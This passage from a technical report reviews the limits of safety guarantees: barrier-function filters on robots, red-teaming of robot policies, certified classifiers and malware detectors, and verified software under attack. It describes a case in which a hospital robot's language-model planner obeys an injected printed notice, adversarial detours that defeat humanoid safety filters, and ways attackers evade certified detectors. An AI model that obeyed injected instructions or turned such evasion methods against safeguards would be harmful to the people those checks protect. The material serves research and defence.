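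Even if the planner always commands full speed, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−t), approaching zero but never becoming negative. If something pushes the robot past the limit, h becomes negative and the condition forces the robot to back away. Ames and colleagues prove the general result. They also show that the condition is no stricter than necessary, in the sense that, under mild assumptions, if any controller can keep a robot inside a bounded safe set, a condition of this form exists for that set.

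The guarantee for the wall robot depends on four assumptions:

- The model of the robot's motion is correct. If a slope carries the robot towards the wall 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, it can end up 10 cm past the limit.
- The sensors are correct. If they overestimate the distance by 20 cm, the robot may come within 30 cm of the wall.
- The motors are strong enough. A robot approaching at 2 m/s with 2 metres to spare has to slow down at 2 m/s² to keep obeying the rule. If it can manage only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall.
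- The list of hazards is complete. This filter takes account of the wall but not of a child standing beside it.

The assumption about the motors is part of the definition. A function h counts as a control barrier function only if the robot has at least one permitted command in every state. Distance alone doesn't meet this condition for anything with inertia. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which can no longer avoid hitting the wall. For the wall robot, h must be the distance to the wall minus the robot's stopping distance.

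### Attacks with ordinary requests

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, attacked seven filters for humanoid robots. One used a control barrier function, two used related methods, and four were variants that loosen the rules when no command satisfies them all.

The attacker in their threat model knows the filter's settings, the positions of obstacles and the robot's next task, and can rehearse in simulation. During the attack, however, the attacker can only make requests, like any other user, and the robot's sensors and software work normally. For example, a visitor might ask a hospital robot that is delivering medicine to fetch a glass of water on the way. Either errand is safe by itself, but the detour leaves the robot in a state from which the filter can't prevent a failure when the original task resumes.

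Bao and colleagues first tested each of the seven filters in simulation, looking for a combination of a detour and a single obstacle that would defeat it. They found at least one for every filter. Because they also chose where to put the obstacle, this shows that such attacks exist, but not that they are common.

They then randomly picked one attack per filter, using only upper-body movement and stationary obstacles, and repeated these attacks on a Unitree G1 humanoid. All seven produced the same kind of failure on the real robot as in simulation.

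A third experiment measured how easily a search program could find attacks in simulated scenarios already known to be vulnerable. The program had 125 attempts per scenario, and 65.5% of them succeeded, compared with 35.2% for detours chosen at random. These successes appear to include runs in which the robot got stuck as well as collisions. The paper's text mentions 35 scenarios and its results table lists 40, and the percentages fit 40.

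The result for random detours is more worrying because it means an ordinary user could cause the same failure by accident. But the result applies only to scenarios selected for being vulnerable. Bao and colleagues don't know how often such scenarios arise in real homes or hospitals, and they note that manufacturers haven't yet built these filters into humanoids' default settings.

### Which assumptions failed

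The tested filters use an index that can combine distance with closing speed, and they require the index to fall at a set rate when it is too high. An example with invented numbers shows why that rate is hard to choose. Suppose a robot's hand should stay 5 cm from an obstacle, and the index is 5 cm minus the distance, plus the closing speed times 0.2 seconds. An index above zero is unsafe. A hand that is 10 cm away and closing at 1 m/s has an index of 15 cm. The arm can brake at up to 15 m/s².

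| Rate at which the index must fall | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 cm per second | The hand hits the obstacle after 0.15 seconds |
| 100 cm per second | The hand comes within 4 cm and then moves away |
| 300 cm per second | The arm would have to brake at 20 m/s², so no command satisfies the filter |

At the lowest rate, the index keeps falling until the collision. The filter meets its requirement, but the requirement doesn't guarantee that the hand stops in time.

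Bao and colleagues saw the same pattern in one of their attacks. A detour made the robot's right arm swing towards an obstacle in front of its chest too fast for the rate set in the filter. Raising the rate prevented the collision, but raising it much further brought the failure back. As the arm moved, the part nearest the obstacle changed, for instance from the wrist to the elbow, and the motors couldn't always move the new part away as fast as the filter required. The range of rates that worked was narrow and differed for each task and obstacle.

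These failures are consistent with the theorem about control barrier functions, which covers a robot that starts in a safe state and always has a permitted command. If the required rate is too high for the motors, the robot has no permitted command. If the rate is too low, the robot is already outside the safe set when the filter intervenes. The theorem then guarantees only that the robot will eventually return, and it may hit something first. In the example, a filter that kept the index at or below zero from the start would have limited the hand to 0.25 m/s at that distance.

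The four variants that loosen the rules always produce a command, but a command that satisfies a loosened rule no longer carries the guarantee.

### Backup controllers and wider margins

Ames and colleagues describe an existing solution from control engineering to the shortage of permitted commands, which is to build h from a backup manoeuvre such as hard braking or a swerve. The filter predicts the path the robot would take if it began the manoeuvre now, and sets h to the smallest clearance along that path. A state then counts as safe only if the manoeuvre would work from there, so the robot always has at least one safe option. Subtracting the stopping distance for the wall robot applies this method with braking as the manoeuvre.

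Since no computer can simulate an endless path, newer "backup" filters predict the robot's path for a fixed time and require it to end in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as standing still. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes the guarantee that such a filter always has a command within the motors' limits. In a simulation in *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an ordinary filter reached a point where no command was permitted, and the system slightly left the safe set and exceeded its power limit. A backup filter intervened earlier and kept the system within every limit.

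Bao and colleagues criticise safety filters for considering only the current step. The seven filters they tested do this, but none of them was a backup filter. Their attacks might well fail against a backup filter, though their experiments can't show whether they would.

Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, point out that a backup filter's performance depends strongly on the chosen manoeuvre and the safe states where it ends. A poor choice makes the robot stop long before it has to, and an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall over. Near people, the filter also has to compare the robot's predicted path with people's predicted positions at the same times, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) explains for moving obstacles in general. The proof therefore needs an assumption about how people move, much as Mobileye's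 needs one about how hard other drivers brake.

The filter must also finish its calculation in time. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster, learned approximation of its filter, but the guarantee covers only the exact version. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to certify in advance that a filter will always have an allowed command available, but the method is for linear systems, and a humanoid's motion is far from linear.

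Wider margins can absorb errors in the sensors or the motion model if engineers know how large the errors can get. An extra 10 cm is enough for the wall robot on the slope. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses errors in the motion model. But a humanoid with a wide margin around every limb may be unable to work in a cluttered kitchen. Neither a margin nor a backup manoeuvre helps if nobody listed the hazard or if the robot is safely doing the wrong job.

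### The wrong job, done safely

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) consider a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to 103. The language model that plans its route treats the notice as a new order, and the robot delivers the medicine to the wrong station without touching anyone or breaking a speed limit.

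Chepuri and Srivastava propose a second check. The operator digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. The robot acts only if a safety gate finds the action physically safe and an authorisation gate finds it within the signed mission. A notice can change what the planner proposes but not the mission. They prove that no unauthorised action gets through, assuming attackers can't forge signatures and the software describes each action correctly.

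In the researchers' first test, the safety gate alone let through all eleven unauthorised actions, while the two gates together stopped all eleven. The first result was certain in advance, because the researchers had built every action to satisfy the safety rules. It shows that the gap exists, but it does not measure how often real attacks would get past a safety filter. The two gates also accepted all seven legitimate actions. Even if those seven had been a random sample of legitimate work, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrongful rejections would extend up to 41%.

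Another 240 trials used two language models as planners. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the false instructions in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of its 120. The authorisation gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. All the experiments ran in software that handles actions as symbols, without a robot or a physical simulator.

In one early failure, the operator intended the robot to return to base only when its battery was low, but the encoded mission left out that condition. The gate therefore let the robot return at the wrong time, and rejected the action only after the researchers added the condition. The proof still held, because it applies to the mission as signed, even if the operator meant something else.

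An authorisation gate would not necessarily stop the attacks on humanoids either. If every user may request errands, a request for the glass of water is authorised. Bao and colleagues suggest refusing new requests once a task is scheduled. The gate could enforce this rule, but the robot would be somewhat less convenient to use.

### Red-teaming robots that have no proof

Many robots now run on neural networks, called policies, that turn camera images directly into movements. Nobody has proved these policies safe, so developers depend on stress tests. Tests on real robots are slow and can break the machines. Bao and colleagues limited their real-robot tests partly because a collision could have ruined a $50,000 robot.

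In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to predict a robot's failures without running it in difficult conditions. They take photographs from the robot's normal work and use an image generator to change one thing, such as the colour of the lighting or the height of the table. They then measure how far each edited image lies from the training images in the policy's internal representation. They predict a failure for each image whose distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the method predicts the correct failure rate in normal conditions.

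More than 500 trials on a real robot arm tested the predictions for two policies under twelve changed conditions. Each policy grasped the right object about 65% of the time in normal conditions. For one policy, raising or lowering the table cut this to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. The method correctly predicted which of these changes was worse. Predicted and measured success rates differed by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other.

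With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average difference of up to about 9 points, so the first set of predictions was about as accurate as the experiment could show. The second set was clearly less accurate. The method can't detect changes that a camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object, and it predicts whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone.

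In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for harm caused by six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In each simulated scene, they left the instruction unchanged and added one hazardous or fragile object near the robot's usual path. If nothing went wrong, they moved the object closer to where the arm had gone and tried again, up to ten times. It was still possible for the robot to complete the task safely.

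The share of runs with the targeted unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for the model OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. Models that were better at ordinary tasks tended to behave unsafely more often. An improved version of OpenVLA completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 76.5% for the original, but its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 64.9% to 90.5%. A model that carries out instructions more reliably is also more likely to reach the hazard. As in the CARS tests, these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use.

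The researchers then trained a monitor to stop the robot when its internal activity resembled that of earlier unsafe runs. This cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new tasks. Success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 and 10 percentage points. The monitor is useful, but a large risk remains because the attack still works almost half the time on new tasks.

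Zhang and colleagues tried the same idea on real Franka robot arms, with a knife lying on the target object or cups standing in the arm's way. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of runs. This is good evidence that the problem is real, but ten runs per task are too few to measure its size precisely. Nine unsafe runs out of ten, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to almost 100%.

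The hardware tests of the humanoids and the Franka arms show that failures found in simulation also occur on real robots. They don't show how many real failures the simulations miss, because the researchers tested only the kinds of scene that had already produced failures in simulation. Majumdar and colleagues tested all twelve of their conditions on the real arm, including those where they expected the robot to do well, so their experiment could also reveal failures the method had missed.

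## Certified classifiers and malware detectors

The robots in the last section failed when someone changed the table height or moved a cup. An image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "stop sign" to a picture, can fail after a change too small for a person to see. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small change to each pixel raises a wrong label's score fastest, make that change and repeat.

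Many early defences lasted only until someone designed a better attack. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recall in *RS-Del* that attackers defeated six of the nine defence papers accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference months before the event, and another thirteen defences soon afterwards. Researchers developed robustness certificates to end this cycle. A certificate guarantees, for a single input, that no change smaller than a radius R alters the classifier's answer. For images, the size of a change is usually its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.

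### Randomized smoothing

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from 2024, describes randomized smoothing as the strongest certification method at the time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard procedure:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every pixel value, and classify each copy. The most common label becomes the candidate.
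2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. The formula is for two classes, but it also works for more if all the other labels are treated as a single class.

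The proof considers the worst classifier that would still give the candidate label to a share p of the noisy copies. When an attacker changes the image, the noisy copies all shift with it. The worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to this shift. If the shift has size d, its share for the candidate label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for neural networks of any size.

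With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A change of size 0.5 would leave the label with at least 91% of the vote, and a change of 1.16 could bring it down to half. Spreading a change of 1.16 evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image alters each value by about 0.76 of a brightness level out of 255, so the certificate doesn't cover an attack that changes every value by one level. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a more concentrated change of size 1 could alter one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8.

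The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image, because p is estimated from a sample. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, R can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

Certifying one image took 110 seconds. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds. With so few copies, an attacker who stays just inside the radius can bring the vote close enough to even that the program often abstains. The program will rarely return a wrong label, but repeated abstentions are still a problem for a car that needs to identify a road sign.

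### The best certified results

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Researchers can also attack the classifier and report its accuracy under attack. *LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy against the best possible attack, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. As in the privacy audits, a gap between the bounds may come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both.

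The main alternative to smoothing limits how much the network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K·d, the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. If a two-class network answers "yes" when its output is positive, its certified radius is the absolute value of the output divided by K. Computing this radius takes one run of the network and involves no sampling error.

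Finding a small K is difficult. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the product allows a factor of 1,024, even if the whole network never comes close to that. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build their network from operations that preserve distances, so the product stays at 1. They train versions with up to two billion parameters. The table compares results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. BRONet was the strongest earlier network of this type.

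| ImageNet classifier | Radius | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's result at radius 1 is eight percentage points better than the previous best for Lipschitz methods, but well below what smoothing achieved in 2019. Smoothing has also improved since then, and Huang and colleagues cite a later smoothed classifier with 71% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten categories, the best LipNeXt model reaches 92.7% accuracy on clean images and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, but only 55.8% at 0.42.

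So even the best certified classifiers give up a lot of accuracy for protection against changes that are mostly invisible.

### Detectors that certify edited bytes

Malware detectors face attackers every day, so they are a natural use for certificates. Many detectors examine a file without running it, and some feed its raw bytes to a neural network. Attackers alter the file so that the detector classifies it as harmless but the program still does its damage.

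Huang and colleagues' method, RS-Del, deletes bytes at random because adding fractional noise to them makes no sense. It makes 1,000 copies of a file, deletes each byte in each copy with a fixed probability, such as 99.5%, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. It then uses another 4,000 copies to calculate a radius, the number of bytes an attacker can insert, delete or replace without changing the majority answer.

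The radius is largest when the network labels every shortened copy of a file as malware. If an attacker then inserts r bytes, the chance that a shortened copy of the new file loses all of them is 0.995^r. Such a copy is also a shortened copy of the original, so the network labels it as malware. "Malware" therefore keeps at least half the vote as long as 0.995^r is at least one half, which is true for up to 138 inserted bytes.

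The median certified radius in the tests was 137 bytes, close to this limit. Accuracy on clean files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network, and certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median radius to 688 but cut clean accuracy to 83.7%. Attackers rarely want a harmless file to look malicious, so a better option is to favour the malware class. Changing the voting threshold raised the median radius for malware to 578 bytes with almost no loss of accuracy, while the radius for harmless files fell to 10.

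Huang and colleagues argue that 128 bytes is a useful amount. They scanned a sample of files with a common set of hand-written detection rules, and 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. But attacks on neural networks often change many more bytes than that. The researchers ran five published attacks on 500 malicious files against a version of RS-Del that deletes 97% of bytes and has a median radius of only 22. They counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts fooled the detector.

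| Attack | Median change | Success against undefended network | Success against RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| Edit unused header bytes | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Move code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Fill unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| Add sections from harmless files | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

The table gives the stronger version of each attack where the researchers tried two. A 137-byte certificate would typically cover the first two attacks, but these rarely fooled even the undefended network. The others change at least a hundred times as many bytes as the certificate covers, and RS-Del did not reliably protect against them. It made two of them less successful and one more successful. On a second dataset, adding sections from harmless files defeated RS-Del every time but the undefended network only 76.2% of the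 time.

RS-Del is also slow. Creating 1,000 shortened copies of a one-megabyte file took about nine seconds on a desktop computer.

### Voting by chunks

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) certifies much larger changes by using the fact that attackers usually add content in a single block, because scattered edits would break the program. The detector pads each section of the file to a whole number of chunks, typically of 512 bytes, classifies every chunk separately and takes a majority vote. An inserted block of b bytes can affect at most b/512 chunks, rounded up, plus one. If the chunks labelled malicious outnumber the rest by at least that many, the classification can't change. A file with 180 chunks labelled malicious and 16 labelled harmless would still be classified as malicious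 after an attacker inserted a block of about 83,000 bytes.

Gibert and colleagues then combined several published attacks and ran them on 500 malicious files. The table shows the share of files each detector caught, for three kinds of neural network.

| Network | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Chunk voting, clean | Chunk voting, attacked | Chunk voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
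| MalConv | 94.2% | 33.0% | 96.8% | 85.2% | 81.6% |
| MalConvGCT | 95.0% | 81.0% | 97.0% | 83.0% | 69.6% |
| AvastConv | 97.8% | 31.2% | 94.2% | 79.2% | 73.0% |

For MalConv with chunk voting, the detection rate against the best attack of this type and size lies in a narrow range, between 81.6% and 85.2%. For MalConvGCT, chunk voting hardly improved the detection rate under attack, but it guarantees that no attack of this type and size can push the rate below 69.6%. The undefended network has no such guarantee, so a better attack of the same size could reduce its 81.0% to any level.

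Chunk voting beats RS-Del by a wide margin in the same experiment, but the comparison is unfair. Gibert and colleagues set RS-Del to delete 3% of bytes, while Huang and colleagues deleted 97% in their attack tests. By RS-Del's own formula, a 3% deletion rate certifies no edits.

Chunk voting also offers no guarantee once an attacker doubles the file's size, because the added chunks can then outvote the original ones. For MalConv, certified accuracy is 94.9% when the attacker inserts content equal to 10% of the file, 85.6% at 50%, 43.1% at 90% and zero at 100%. Gibert and colleagues tested only files of up to one megabyte, so the 2.1 MB that attackers typically added in the tests of RS-Del would have exceeded the certificate's limit for every one of those files.

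### Certifying what attackers can do

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue against certifying malware detectors only for changes up to a certain size. An altered image has to look normal to a person, but nobody looks at a program's bytes, so an attacker can change as many as necessary provided the program still works. They propose listing the kinds of changes an attacker can make and certifying the detector against any number of them.

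Their detector uses features that the attacker can increase but not easily reduce, such as the number of sections or imported functions. Its malware score never falls when a feature rises, so nothing the attacker adds can make the file look safer. The guarantee has no radius, but it holds only if the attacker can't reduce these features, and an attacker with the malware's source code can remove imported functions. The researchers also had only 40 suitable features, compared with thousands in standard detectors. Their second design, ERDALT, learns from example attacks what attackers can do, and they describe it as only empirically robust.

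A certificate can also lack a valid proof. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) summarises each file as 2,381 numerical features. To make each noisy copy, the method sets about 20% of the features to zero and adds Gaussian noise to 10% of the rest. It then calculates a radius with the formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p), but the proof of that formula requires noise on every value.

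Suppose a detector labels a file malicious if one feature is at least 1, and a file's value is exactly 1. The feature stays unchanged in 72% of copies, becomes zero in 20% and receives noise in 8%, half of which remain at 1 or above. So 76% of copies count as malicious, and with σ = 0.3 the formula gives a radius of about 0.21. But lowering the feature by 0.001 makes the 72% count as harmless and reverses the vote. As with the division step in DP-SGD, the proof is about a different mechanism. The attack tests don't make up for this, because even the undefended detector caught 99.8% of the files that Giri and colleagues disguised with a code-rewriting program.

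### Rounding errors

Rounding errors, which Mironov exploited in privacy software, can also invalidate certificates. If a program calculates a radius slightly larger than the true one, an attacker can look for a counterexample between the two. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found such counterexamples in more than 50% of attempts on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% on a neural network. In these cases the proof and the test truly contradict each other, and the error is in the trusted base, which includes the computer's arithmetic.

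Rounding errors can invalidate a robustness check, but the problem is probably small for most image classifiers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that a counterexample requires rounding errors larger than the margin by which the image passed the check plus any slack in the check itself. For ordinarily trained networks using 32-bit numbers, the errors are very small and most test images pass by a wide margin. Networks that run in coarser number formats need a separate check. Developers can remove the problem with interval arithmetic, which Jin and colleagues recommend. This method tracks an upper and a lower limit for every calculated number, so the program can always report the cautious end of the range.

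### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate can be mathematically correct and still give little security. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the whole field, although some of them develop certificates themselves. Their paper shares an author with Huang and colleagues' work on RS-Del and with the work on rounding errors.

A certificate doesn't show that a classifier's answer is right. A classifier that labels every image "cat" never changes its answer, so every image gets a certificate. Researchers can report certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a deployed system doesn't have correct labels for its inputs.

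The input may also have been attacked before the system certified it. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign by 3 units, well beyond its certified radius of 1.16, and the classifier labels 99% of noisy copies of the new picture "speed limit". The system will certify "speed limit" with a radius of 1.16. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around the wrong answer to measure how strong an attack is.

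Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information a deployed system gets is the absence of a certificate. That goes too far if the defender has good reason to believe that attackers can make only small changes. If a picture arrives with a certified radius of 1.16 and nobody could have changed it by more than 1, the original must have had the same label. That label may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the mistake.

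Their third objection is that certificates can help attackers. The radius marks a region that contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker who knows the radius can search outside that region. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This is sensible, but it won't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model and can calculate the radius.

Certificates also cover only one type of change. A slight rotation that a person would hardly notice can change a picture's pixel values by far more than any certified radius. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other protections, and they call the result "security theater". They accept that a partial defence can still improve security, but think users are likely enough to misunderstand the guarantee that the harm outweighs the benefit.

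Cohen and colleagues present certificates as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attacks and defences. They are right inside the certified radius, apart from rounding and the small chance of a sampling error, but attackers can make changes larger than the radius. Larger changes to an image eventually become visible to people, though today's certificates stop far short of that point. Attackers lose little by making larger changes to malware, so existing attacks can get around a 137-byte certificate. Chunk voting does make attacks harder. A few hundred added bytes can fool an undefended detector, but an attacker may have to double the size of the file to outvote its original chunks.

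## Formally verified software under attack

Malware often enters a computer through a bug in an ordinary program, so another defence is to leave fewer bugs to exploit. Formally verified software comes with a machine-checked proof that its code meets a specification. In the best-known test of such software, professional hackers attacked drones and a helicopter for weeks at a time but did not break the isolation that engineers had proved.

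### The HACMS quadcopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the test as part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) project, which ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is the main account. The project assumed that attackers know everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but have no physical access to it, and that the hardware works correctly.

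The red team first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. These findings helped the engineers decide what to prove.

The engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including the flight control and radio code, in a language that prevents memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They proved three properties:

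- The software has no memory errors.
- The drone ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the drone.

An attacker who jams the radio can still stop messages from reaching the drone, and the third property allows for this. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in, although according to Cofer (2018) the team had all the design documents, models, analysis results and source code.

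This result is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems. The original quadcopter had no security, so a simple credential check might have stopped the first attack even without a proof. Six weeks of failed attacks also don't rule out that a better team could succeed.

### An attacker already inside

The next round tested a proof more directly. The engineers installed seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system and the only part that needs full control of the machine. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and about 480,000 lines of proof. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct, and another nine improving their proof tools.

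The proof shows that the code meets its specification. Further proofs show that seL4 can divide a computer into partitions that cannot interfere with each other, and that the compiled program behaves as the C code does. The compiler therefore no longer has to be trusted.

On the quadcopter, one partition held the verified code that communicates with the ground station. The other ran Linux and an unverified camera application. Boeing set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots, in a similar way. The red team then received administrator rights in the Linux partition, so it could run any code there.

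After six weeks, the red team had neither broken into the vehicles from outside nor escaped from the partition. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but the drone kept flying normally. DARPA repeated the experiment on the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots at the controls, and the red team again could not escape its partition.

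This is better evidence for the isolation proof because the attackers started at the boundary the proof covers. They were in a position to exploit an error in the proof or in how the engineers had configured the partitions. The attack also shows why engineers don't have to verify everything. Nobody had proved anything about Linux or the camera application, and the flight software didn't depend on them.

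In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, announced that the attackers had failed. In the announcement, Heiser doesn't say how many people tried or for how long, so the result adds little to the earlier tests.

### What the red team still found

Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, writes that the red team could not disrupt the re-engineered vehicles in any test after the first. The red team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is less favourable. It credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but lists three kinds of remaining weakness:

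- Some specifications did not match what people wanted. An aircraft left its permitted area despite a geofence, the software meant to keep it inside. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the vehicle's software had a poor model of how fast it could slow down.
- Radio communications still had vulnerabilities. The project had decided early on that many aspects of communications security were out of scope.
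- People who were not experts in the proof tools sometimes believed that they had stronger guarantees than the tools gave.

The ground vehicle's problem resembles the one with braking limits in Mobileye's distance formula. Software that follows its specification perfectly can still let the vehicle crash if the vehicle brakes less sharply than the specification assumes.

Working by hand, the red team also found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. A proof that a drone ignores messages without valid credentials doesn't rule this out, because the copy has the original's credentials. Draper Laboratory later showed that its formal analysis tools could find the same attack in a model of the code. A person had to think of the attack first, but developers could then check for it automatically.

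### The lean-zip experiment

At seL4's rate of about 900 lines of code per person-year of proof, few companies could afford to verify much software. AI may change this, since AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, the compression library described at the start of this report, without human help.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the programmer Kiran Gopinathan's attack on the library. The Claude agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, at roughly 1,500 executions a second. It attacked six parts of the library, including those that unpack ZIP, gzip and tar files. It also wrote 48 files itself, modelled on known attacks against zlib, the standard compression library.

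A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item. The unverified archive reader crashed because it used this number without comparing it with the size of the file. A tiny file could therefore list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would try to allocate more memory than the computer had. The ordinary unzip program checks the number first.

The overflow in the Lean runtime came from an arithmetic error. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It holds the total as a 64-bit number, which can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is at that maximum, the sum wraps past zero to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read the rest of the file into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

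Both failures start with the same unchecked number. One check in the archive reader would have protected lean-zip from both, but other Lean programs would still have had the runtime bug.

Most of the fuzzing did not test the main theorem, which covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip itself has compressed. The fuzzers mostly supplied arbitrary files, as an attacker could. The agent's tools also looked for crashes and memory errors, so they would not have detected silently wrong output. The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is therefore evidence mainly for Lean's general protection against them. In its own assessment, written without knowing about the proofs, Claude also credited the language.

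Some programmers objected online that the post's title was misleading because it suggested an error in the proof, when the proved code had no known bugs. They are right about the proof, and Gopinathan agrees, calling the lack of bugs found in the application code the remarkable part. Gopinathan argues more broadly that verification depends on which properties people choose to prove and which components they choose to trust. That is a fair warning to users, who run the whole program and can lose data through a bug in any part of it.

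### Earlier and later parallels

The same pattern appeared in 2011, when John Regehr and colleagues used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, to test C compilers, which translate source code into machine code. They found 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Fisher and colleagues report that CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which its developers had not yet verified, and in its model of the hardware.

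About six processor-years of testing found no wrongly translated code in the verified middle part of CompCert, but found bugs in that part of every other compiler tested. This is stronger support for a proof than the lean-zip result, because Csmith tested for violations of the same property that CompCert's developers had proved. The developers later fixed and verified the front end too.

The specification can also contain errors. In February 2026 the company CE Labs wrote that nobody had found bugs in the verified code of libcrux, its cryptographic library. Symbolic Software (2026), which had already published five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' libraries, replied that it had found three bugs in the verified code, two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but if it is right about the specification,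 a correct proof would only confirm that the code reproduces the specification's mistakes.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

CompCert and lean-zip failed in parts that their proofs did not cover. In July 2026 the Lean kernel, the small program that checks Lean proofs, failed too. Lean users can construct a proof with any tool, including an AI model, because the kernel checks the finished proof. If the kernel accepts a false proof, care taken elsewhere does not make the result trustworthy.

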